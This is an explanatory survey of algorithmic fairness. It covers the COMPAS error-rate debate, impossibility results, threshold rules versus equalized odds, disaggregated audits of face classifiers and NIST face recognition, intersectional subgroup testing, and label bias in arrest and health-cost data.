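If COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, its false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 38%, given their base rate of 51%. The difference in base rates is therefore enough to produce about 15 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups' false positive rates. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap, while its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants narrowed it.

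This calculation supports Northpointe on one point. No adjustment to the formula could have given the two groups the same PPV, false negative rate and false positive rate without eliminating false positives.

The two-thirds figure depends on which measures we hold fixed, so it does not show that base rates caused two-thirds of the gap. If we instead give Black defendants the same false positive and false negative rates as white defendants, the PPV becomes 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Unequal base rates force a difference in at least one of these measures, but the people who design and use the tool influence which one. The identity is arithmetic on recorded outcomes, so it would still hold if biased policing had inflated one group's base rate.

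Chouldechova checked whether the gap came from defendants with long records. It remained among people with few prior offences and among those charged only with misdemeanours. Among all defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. Recorded reoffending rates may differ by race within these narrower groups too, so the remaining gap could reflect that difference, a fault in the tool, or both.

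Chouldechova also described three options for a developer. The first is to keep the PPV equal and lower the Black false positive rate to the white rate. The false negative rate for Black defendants would then have to rise from 28% to around 70%, and the tool would miss roughly 1,300 Black reoffenders instead of 532. The second is to equalize the PPV and the false negative rate and accept unequal false positive rates, as in the 38% calculation. The third is to let the PPVs differ, for example by using a different threshold for each group. She thought this might be the best choice in some cases, since even a small difference in PPV allows a wide range of error rates.

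### Calibration and balance without a threshold

The identity concerns high and low ratings, so one might hope to escape it by giving judges the probabilities themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict remains. They considered three conditions for a score that assigns each person a probability:

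- Calibration within groups: in each group, the share of people with the outcome at any given score equals that score.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are the counterparts of equal false positive and false negative rates. By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the available information allows perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. If the base rates are equal, assigning everyone the base rate as their score trivially meets all three conditions, but a judge would learn nothing about any individual from it.

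The proof starts from the fact that, in a calibrated score, the probabilities in a group add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Ten people with a score of 0.3 contribute 3 to the total, and 3 of them have the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The average over the whole group must equal the base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

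This equation, like the identity, includes the odds of reoffending. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only if prediction is perfect, with y equal to 1 and x equal to 0. At the Broward County base rates, for example, a calibrated score that averaged 0.6 for reoffenders in both groups would average 0.26 for white defendants who did not reoffend and 0.42 for Black defendants who did not.

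Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies whether the scores come from a formula or from a judge's own probability estimates. The researchers did not recommend any of the conditions over the others.

### The argument for a single threshold

Other researchers favored one side of the conflict. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) asked how a court should decide whom to detain before trial if it wants to prevent violent crime without detaining more people than necessary.

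They assumed that every detention must prevent the same minimum number of violent crimes, on average, to be worthwhile. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, that minimum is 0.25. Detaining someone with a 40% risk of committing a violent crime prevents 0.40 crimes on average, which is worthwhile, while detaining someone with a 10% risk is not. The best rule is therefore to detain everyone whose risk is at least 25%, whatever their race. Any other rule that detains the same number of people must release someone riskier than a person it detains.

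They then proved that the best rule with equal false positive rates also uses thresholds, but generally a different one for each group. For example, a court might detain white defendants with scores above 4 but Black defendants only with scores above 6. It would then release some Black defendants while detaining white defendants who posed the same risk. US courts would probably subject such a rule to strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

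A single threshold usually produces unequal false positive rates because these rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group. If more members of one group are above the threshold, more of those who would not have reoffended will be above it too. This can happen even when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk but more high-risk people in one, and a single threshold gave that group the higher false positive rate.

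Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. To find out whether a court applies a stricter standard to one group, we need to look at people near the threshold, or margin, but an error rate also counts people far from it. In their 2018 review, Corbett-Davies and Goel gave the example of prosecutors who start pursuing minor drug offences that mostly involve Black people. The new defendants have a low risk of violence, so courts release them. The policy arguably harms Black people, yet it lowers their false positive rate by adding people who are correctly rated low risk. With ProPublica's counts, another 1,000 such defendants would reduce the Black false positive rate from 45% to 29%, although the same 805 people would still have misleadingly high scores.

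In the 2023 edition of their review, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors apply the argument to diabetes. They estimate from a survey of about 15,000 US adults that 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have the disease. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% would test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, it would test 79% and 67%, so the false positive rates differ. A health service could screen 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lowering it to 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a worthwhile test, while some white patients would be tested when their risk was too low to justify it. The researchers prove that, for almost every combination of risk distributions, the best rule for patients has unequal false positive rates.

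This argument suits medical screening because the same patient bears the burden of the test and receives the benefit. In pretrial detention, however, the defendant goes to jail and other people become safer. In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel replied that most violent crime involves people who know each other, so the benefits of detention go largely to the defendant's own community. That may justify a single threshold for the community as a whole, but the benefit to others does not compensate a jailed defendant who would not have reoffended.

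### Estimates of the cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's data to estimate what would be lost by requiring statistically equal treatment. They selected 3,377 Black and white defendants and counted arrests for violent crime within two years. Because COMPAS scores are coarse and Northpointe did not develop them for Broward County in particular, the researchers trained their own model without race as an input. Its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS.

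Each rule the researchers tested detained 30% of defendants, matching the share who had COMPAS scores of 5 or more. They repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data, each time using 70% of the defendants to choose thresholds and the other 30% to measure the results. The table compares three fairness constraints with a single threshold.

| Constraint | Detainees below the single threshold | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
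|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates by race | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates by race | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who were not arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. A rule designed only for public safety thus reproduced the pattern that ProPublica had found in COMPAS.

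The increases are relative, so 9% means nine extra violent crimes for every hundred that released defendants would otherwise commit. They are estimates from one county's records, because no court had tried these rules. The calculation treats all violent crimes as equally serious and all detentions as equally harmful, though jailing a single parent does more harm than jailing someone without dependants. It also leaves out long-term effects.

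The result also depends on fixing the detention rate at 30%. A county could equalize false positive rates without more crime by detaining more people, but this would harm the additional people detained. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggested less harmful options that keep a single threshold, such as collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

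Both the risk model and the cost estimates use arrests to measure crime. The researchers acknowledged that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods could distort this measure, but considered violent crime less affected than minor offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that biased arrest data undermine the claim that fairness has a cost at all.

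Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, raises a different objection, about the goal. He argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of the decision maker, such as a lender's profits, and count a departure from those interests as bias. He would instead measure how automated decisions change people's welfare, between and within groups. A single threshold is the best rule only if one accepts the objective it maximizes, and a county could reasonably give more weight to reducing racial inequality in detention.

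### The argument for equal error rates

People who do not reoffend can object if their group has a higher false positive rate because, as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Chouldechova measured the harm using a hypothetical rule that gives the maximum sentence to everyone with a medium or high score and the minimum to everyone else. Under this rule, among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. With a minimum of zero and a maximum of one year, ProPublica's rates imply that, even though the scores are calibrated, the average sentence would be 5.4 months for Black defendants who did not reoffend and 2.8 months for white defendants who did not.

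In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed error-rate balance under the name *equalized odds* and used incentives to argue for it. They showed how to achieve it by adjusting an existing score. The adjustment sets a separate threshold for each group, and sometimes chooses at random between two thresholds, so that the groups have the same true and false positive rates.

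Those rates must be achievable for every group, so the adjusted tool can perform only as well as the worst of the groups' ROC curves allows. A lender who predicts repayment poorly for one group would therefore lose accuracy for all applicants, which gives the lender a reason to collect better information about that group. Without the requirement, the poor predictions would instead harm creditworthy members of the group. The criterion also permits a perfect predictor, which a rule requiring equal shares of each group to receive loans would exclude whenever repayment rates differ.

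Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker criterion, *equal opportunity*, which applies only to people with the favourable outcome. For loans, people who would repay must have the same chance of approval in every group. In pretrial decisions, the people with the favourable outcome are those who do not reoffend, so the criterion requires equal false positive rates.

In reply, Corbett-Davies and Goel argued that a higher false positive rate need not mean that a tool has worse information about a group. When they modelled violent reoffending in Broward County, the AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They also showed that a developer could equalize the rates by making the predictions worse. They merged high-risk and low-risk Black defendants into larger and larger groups and gave everyone in a group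 its average risk. With a detention threshold of 25%, the Black false positive rate fell to the white rate only when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. Whether this tool detained a Black defendant would depend more on the group they were put in than on their own risk.

This example is a strong objection to treating equal false positive rates as a sufficient test of fairness. It is a weaker objection to equalized odds, which also requires equal false negative rates. With an AUC of 0.57 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, the score would normally flag a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders at the same false positive rate, so it would fail equalized odds.

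Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is an important reason to suspect that a tool is unfair, though it does not make the tool unfair in itself. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly flagged about three Black defendants for every two it wrongly rated low risk. For white defendants, the ratio was about three to four.

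Her measure differs from error-rate balance. If COMPAS's error rates for Black defendants had matched those for white defendants, it would have wrongly flagged about one Black defendant for every two it wrongly rated low risk, and the ratios for the two groups would still have differed. She treats a gap as a reason to investigate, so her position is easier to reconcile with the case for a single threshold than a strict requirement of equal errors.

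### Scores that ignore useful information

Calibration is also only a partial test, as the redlining example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed. They imagined a decision maker who wants to release every white defendant. In each racial group, 20% of defendants reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk of at least 30%. The tool uses prior arrests and other facts to assign Black defendants risks of 10%, 20% or 40%. It ignores those facts for white defendants and assigns them all a risk of 20%, so the court releases every one of them.

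The table assumes 100 defendants in each group, with 40 Black defendants at 10%, 40 at 20% and 20 at 40%.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 20 | 20 |
| Detained | 20 | 0 |
| Detained, but would not have reoffended | 12 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 0% |
| AUC | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Every score is calibrated, and the court applies one threshold to everyone. The false positive rates and AUCs differ here, so an evaluator who checked them would notice a problem that a calibration test would miss. But the same figures could arise without deliberate manipulation if the court had no useful information about white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organization had discarded information on purpose.

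The case for a single threshold therefore depends on whether the scores measure risk well for everyone. COMPAS scores overstate women's risk relative to men's. Among people with a score of 7, about 55% of women and 65% of men reoffended, according to the 2023 review by Corbett-Davies and Goel. Comparing the scores only by race would not have revealed this difference. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a court that detained everyone with a score of at least 7 would hold women to a stricter standard.

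Hardt and colleagues proved a more general limit on what such tests can detect. They constructed two situations in which a lender predicts who will repay. In one, the most accurate score combines an applicant's financial record with group membership, or with a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the most accurate score is income, which directly affects repayment and differs between groups. Many people would object to the first score but accept the second. Yet the scores, outcomes and group memberships have the same joint distribution in both situations, so calibration, error rates, AUC and any other measure computed from them give the same results. To tell the situations apart, an evaluator must know what the inputs mean and how they relate to the outcome.

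### Choosing a measure and defending the choice

No single figure, overall or by group, is therefore enough to show that a model is fair. Legislators have sometimes tried to mandate one measure. A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. Most official guidance leaves the choice open, and Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI* that policy frameworks for AI offer little help in choosing between competing versions of fairness.

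The choice depends partly on how bad each error is, which evaluators cannot learn from a test set. Chouldechova cites estimates that, where officials use recidivism tools, missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. If correct decisions do no harm, a ratio of 2.6 implies flagging anyone whose risk of reoffending is above about 28%, and a ratio of 15 lowers that threshold to about 6%. In Broward County, where 39% of white and 51% of Black defendants reoffended, a 6% threshold would probably flag almost everyone. The two groups' false positive rates would then be nearly equal because both would be close to 100%. An evaluator who reports equal error rates, or equal PPVs, should therefore explain why that measure suits the decision and also publish the measures on which the groups differ.

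## Testing group by group: how disaggregated evaluation became a method, from 2018

Evaluators can publish error rates by group only if the test data include enough people from each group, and in 2017 the standard collections of face photographs did not. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a more balanced collection and used it to test three commercial products that classify a face as male or female. Their study was the first audit of such products by both sex and skin type.

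### The Gender Shades audit

Researchers usually gathered test photographs by running face-detection software over large sets of images and keeping the faces it found. If the detector missed some kinds of faces, the test set lacked them. One standard test of face recognition, a collection of celebrity photographs called LFW, was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. A system with a reported accuracy of 97.35% on LFW could have worked badly for Black women without lowering that figure much.

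Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the skin type of people in two newer collections. The US government had released one, IJB-A, as a geographically diverse set and avoided face detectors when choosing its images. The other, Adience, was a test for classifying sex and age. The table compares both with the new collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark.

| | People labelled | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
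|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments | 1,270 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

IJB-A had only 22 darker-skinned women, so a single mistake would change their error rate by almost five percentage points.

For the new collection, Buolamwini and Gebru used official portraits of members of parliament. They picked countries that ranked high for women's share of seats: Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa for darker skin, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden for lighter skin. Three annotators recorded each person's sex from names, titles and appearance. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

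In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None of the companies had published how well its product performed on existing tests of this task.

| Product | Overall accuracy | Error rate, darker-skinned women | Error rate, darker-skinned men | Error rate, lighter-skinned women | Error rate, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
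| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer comparing overall accuracy would have chosen Microsoft. Its product had the lowest error rate for darker-skinned women but still misclassified one in five of them, which the overall figure did not show. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits but between 61% and 72% of each product's errors.

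If the test set had the same mix of people as IJB-A, an older collection, and each group's error rate stayed the same, the overall accuracy of IBM's product would rise from 88% to about 95% and that of Microsoft's from 94% to about 98%.

Portraits from the European parliaments tended to have higher resolution, so photo quality might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, whose 437 portraits were consistent in quality and covered the widest range of skin types. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 24% for Microsoft, 33% for IBM and 36% for Face++, and no product exceeded 6% for any other group, so photo quality is unlikely to be the main cause. Skin colour itself may not be the cause either, since it may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting as a man or woman that were rare in the companies' training data.

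### The re-audit

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The three companies in the first audit had all released new versions by then.

| Product | Overall error, 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
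| IBM | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |

All three original companies also reduced their overall error, by 6 to 8 percentage points, so they narrowed the gap without losing accuracy. Amazon's overall error in 2018 was lower than IBM's or Face++'s in 2017, yet its product misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

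The re-audit does not prove that the first audit caused the improvement, as a commentary in Communications of the ACM points out. Amazon and Kairos are a weak comparison group because nobody had measured their products on these portraits in 2017. The new versions may also have improved more on official portraits than on other photographs.

### Face recognition results from NIST

Classifying a face as male or female is a different task from face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests recognition algorithms that developers submit, and in 2019 it reported that most of them performed differently across demographic groups.

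NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a newer test of searches through a database of about 350,000 people. In this test, a false positive is a match between someone who is not in the database and someone who is. NIST divides people into eight groups by sex and four regions of birth, using country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. Each algorithm has one threshold for everyone, because a system in use generally can't change its threshold to suit the person in the photograph. NIST sets the threshold so that 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database gives a false positive.

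The gaps vary widely between algorithms. NIST highlights one whose false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. At that ratio, about two in five searches for East Asian women who were not in the database would produce a false match. Another algorithm's rate was about 19 times as high for West African women as for Eastern European women. With a third algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

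These ratios partly depend on how many people from each group are in the database, since each additional person adds another chance of a false match. The database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Dividing each group's rate by its size, an approximation that NIST uses, lowers the ratio for East Asian women from 200 to about 60 and raises the ratio for West African women from 19 to about 50.

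NIST also compares photographs in pairs, which lets it examine age as well. It set one algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. When both photographs showed people of the same sex, age band and country of birth, the rate was 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Both rates are higher than the overall rate, probably because people who share these characteristics look more alike.

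False negatives, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, differ much less between groups than false positives do. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many false negatives to poor photography, such as underexposure of dark skin. False positives occur even with excellent photographs and can arise when a group is rare in the training data, so better cameras would do little to reduce them.

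Higher accuracy has not solved the problem either. In *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk, Grother said that a search with a leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the database and the photographs are good and not too many years apart, but he listed demographics among the caveats. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that, as of March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States were linked to misidentification by face recognition software. It also describes the case of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose software wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Regulators banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years, and noted more false positives in shops that served mostly Black and Asian communities.

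### The steps of an evaluation

Gender Shades and NIST's tests follow the same basic procedure:

1. Choose the groups.
2. Choose the measure, and the threshold if the measure needs one.
3. Choose or collect the test data.
4. Compute the measure for each group, with its uncertainty.
5. Compare the groups.
6. Decide what to do about any differences.

Solon Barocas and colleagues (2021) argue in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that the choices an evaluator makes throughout a disaggregated evaluation affect what it can find. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2019) had already proposed recording many of these choices in a model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a model. The card states the model's intended uses, the groups and measures in the evaluation, and the source of the test data. It also gives results for single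 attributes and for combinations of them. In their sample card for software that detects smiles, a much larger share of the "smiling" labels were wrong for older men than for other groups. A model card does not ensure that the developer made good choices, but it lets readers see which groups the developer left out.

Any choice of groups hides differences within them. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead of race because skin colour varies greatly among people whom Americans class as Black. But the Fitzpatrick scale they used is coarse for darker skin, since three of its six types cover people usually seen as white. NIST's paired comparisons showed a high false match rate for older Nigerian women, which its database test could not have revealed because it leaves out age.

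As in the COMPAS dispute, the choice of measure can reverse the result. Face++ classified 79% of women and 99% of men correctly, so it seemed to work far better for men. Yet 99% of the faces it labelled female were women, while only 85% of those it labelled male were men. Someone who compared these predictive values would conclude that the product worked better for women. (*Gender Shades* calls the first pair of figures "PPV" and the second "true positive rate", the opposite of the usual terms.)

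A confidence threshold can also hide errors. IBM ran its own version of the Gender Shades test on its new product and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM counted only the faces for which the software's confidence was above 99%. This could be a fair test of a product that gives no answer when its confidence is low, but IBM's figure leaves out the faces that were hardest to classify.

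Test data can leave out hard cases in less obvious ways. Official portraits are well lit and show people facing the camera, so error rates would probably be higher on ordinary photographs. Raji and Buolamwini also left out any portrait in which a product failed to find a face. If a product missed faces more often in one group, its published error rate for that group would be too low.

Uncertainty matters most for small groups. IBM's 34.7% error rate for darker-skinned women in 2017 comes from about 270 portraits, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 41%. For lighter-skinned men the interval is about 0% to 1.5%, so chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The South African portraits included only 27 lighter-skinned women. Microsoft's product made no errors on them, but the data are consistent with a true error rate as high as 12%.

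The size of a gap also depends on the comparison. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was 23 percentage points above its overall rate, 29 points above the rate for everyone else and 34 points above the rate for lighter-skinned men. The first comparison understates the gap because the overall rate includes darker-skinned women. Using ratios instead of differences can also give a different impression, as it did for the two COMPAS cutoffs.

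The right response to a gap depends on its cause and on who bears the errors. NIST recommends a threshold that keeps false positives acceptably low for the group with the highest rate. This protects that group without treating anyone differently, but the software misses more true matches in every group. The trade-off may be worthwhile when the police search for a suspect, since a false match can put an innocent person in jail. An evaluator should decide how large a gap is acceptable before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to call almost any gap small.

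### Combinations of attributes

Testing one attribute at a time can miss a large disparity. Suppose a risk tool assesses 400 people who will not reoffend, 100 in each combination of race and sex. The table shows how many people in each group it wrongly flags as high risk.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| White | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50 of 200 (25%) |
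| Both races | 50 of 200 (25%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

The false positive rate is 25% for each race and for each sex, so separate tests by race and by sex would show no difference. But Black men and white women are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as Black women and white men.

Michael Kearns and colleagues (2018) call this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their example, a classifier gives a positive result only to Black men and white women. This can happen without the developer intending it, because software that is constrained only to equalize error rates by race and by sex may do so by letting high rates in one combination of race and sex offset low rates in another.

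Real disparities rarely cancel out completely, but error rates broken down by a single attribute can still mislead. In Gender Shades, IBM's error rate was 20% for women and 22% for darker-skinned people, but 35% for darker-skinned women. The figures for Face++ are more misleading. Its error rate was lowest for darker-skinned men, at 0.7%, but its rates by skin type alone, 16.5% for darker-skinned people and 4.7% for lighter-skinned people, suggest that it worked badly for darker skin in general.

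Testing every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,048 possible groups besides the whole population, because each attribute can be present, absent or ignored. Many of those groups would contain few people or none.

Kearns and colleagues treat the search for the worst-treated group as a prediction problem. A learning algorithm, the auditor, looks for a rule based on the protected attributes that picks out people with an unusually high or low false positive rate. A second algorithm then adjusts the classifier to reduce that disparity, and the two steps repeat. They proved that no efficient method can be expected to find the worst group in every case, but in practice, ordinary learning algorithms can often find badly treated groups.

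Their method also gives less weight to small groups. It multiplies the gap in false positive rates by a measure of the group's size, so a 50-point gap for 1% of the population counts about as much as a 5-point gap for 10%. The weighting keeps the auditor from acting on chance results in tiny groups, but a classifier could still pass with a very high false positive rate for a small group.

### Groups that nobody named in advance

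Such an auditor can search only recorded attributes. Medical datasets often omit important differences between patients, a problem called *hidden stratification*. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) studied a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, but 0.77 for those who did not. The overall AUC of 0.87 therefore overstated how well the model would find untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

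*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (October 2026) tests a way to find such groups automatically. The researchers trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on 178,684 chest X-rays and kept 22,281 for the final test. In that test, the model was 87% accurate but detected only 47% of enlarged hearts.

They then used CLIP, an image model not designed for medicine, to represent each X-ray's appearance as a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm sorted the X-rays into 15 groups using these numbers and the heart model's predictions. Because the algorithm did not use the true diagnoses, a hospital could apply it to new patients before their diagnoses are known. The researchers measured performance in each group and checked which recorded characteristics were unusually common there.

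| | 17 groups from patient and image records | 15 discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| AUC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

One discovered group consisted largely of men with a high body mass index. The model was 89% accurate for this group, slightly above its overall accuracy, but it detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. Accuracy was high because few of these patients had an enlarged heart. Results for the known groups did not reveal the problem, since the model detected 48% of cases among men overall and 47% among the most obese patients.

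Part of the wider spread comes from the method. The algorithm uses the model's predictions to form groups, so it tends to put patients with similar predictions together. A group of only patients whom the model rates positive would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, even if the model had no bias against any recognizable kind of patient. The group with the lowest accuracy is close to this extreme, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%, and the researchers could not link it to any recorded patient or image characteristic. The ranges in the table therefore cannot be compared directly to show how much ordinary subgroup tests miss.

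A test on X-rays gives better evidence that the method can find real hidden groups. The researchers added two artificial marks to the images, a bright line and a hospital tag, and made both more common among patients with enlarged hearts. Without any information about the marks, the algorithm separated all four combinations: neither mark, only the line, only the tag, and both. An evaluator who knew about only one mark would have missed much of the difference in performance.

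In the original X-rays, the group with the second-lowest accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers. The researchers retrained the model to do better on this group, and its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker patients rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test X-rays had pacemaker labels, so chance could account for the improvement.

The groups also depend on the image model. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, four of the 15 groups were linked to lung disease, compared with none before. Other groups remained unexplained in both versions. For these, the researchers recommend that a specialist examine the X-rays for a shared feature that the records omit. If the model performs poorly on a group, a hospital could send those patients to a doctor instead of relying on the model, even before anyone knows why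 it fails.

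## When the recorded outcome is itself biased: arrests, costs and flawed datasets, from 2019

Every measure described so far compares a model's predictions with a label. If the labels are wrong more often for one group than for another, a problem called *label bias*, the measures will be wrong too. Testing each group separately does not help, because those results depend on the same faulty labels.

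Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 300 in each group reoffend. Police arrest all 300 reoffenders in group B but only 200 in group A, and never arrest anyone wrongly. A risk tool based on arrest records flags 200 people in group A and 400 in group B.

| | Group A, judged by arrests | Group A, judged by offences | Group B, judged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 30% | 30% |
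| PPV | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Low-rated people who reoffended | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 86% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 3% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Measured by arrests, the tool is 81% accurate overall, and people with the same rating are rearrested at the same rate in both groups. The two groups actually reoffend at the same rate, so base rates explain none of the gap in false positive rates. The tool flags twice as many people in group B, and the true gap is 20 percentage points, compared with 13 when measured by arrests. An evaluator using arrest records could still attribute part of the gap to group B's higher recorded base rate, as Northpointe did for COMPAS. The records don't distinguish the 100 reoffenders whom police missed in group A from people who did not reoffend.

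### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates cited in the paper. The algorithm automatically selects patients whose risk scores are in the 97th percentile or above. For patients between the 55th and 96th percentiles, their doctor helps decide.

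The label was the cost of a patient's future health care. Cost data are easy to obtain, and sicker patients generally cost more to treat. But because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. A model that predicts costs correctly will therefore give Black patients lower scores than their health needs warrant.

Obermeyer and colleagues could detect this because they had data on patients' health as well as their costs. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses on average than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those receiving extra help, and removing the disparity would have raised that to 46.5%.

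Cost seemed a good stand-in for health by some measures of predictive accuracy, so a developer who relied on them would have had little reason to look further. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that he hoped developers would run basic audits for "a parity of predictions" before a product reaches patients. Such an audit would have to compare the predictions with illness, because comparing them with cost could miss the bias. On regulation, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) similarly argues that auditors should record who chose the prediction target, what alternatives they considered, and why the target represents the underlying goal.

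The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%. The new target may still understate need, because patients with poor access to care are also less likely to be diagnosed.

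### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Criminal justice researchers rarely have a second measure like this, because police never learn of many crimes. Drug offences are the clearest case of bias in arrests. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

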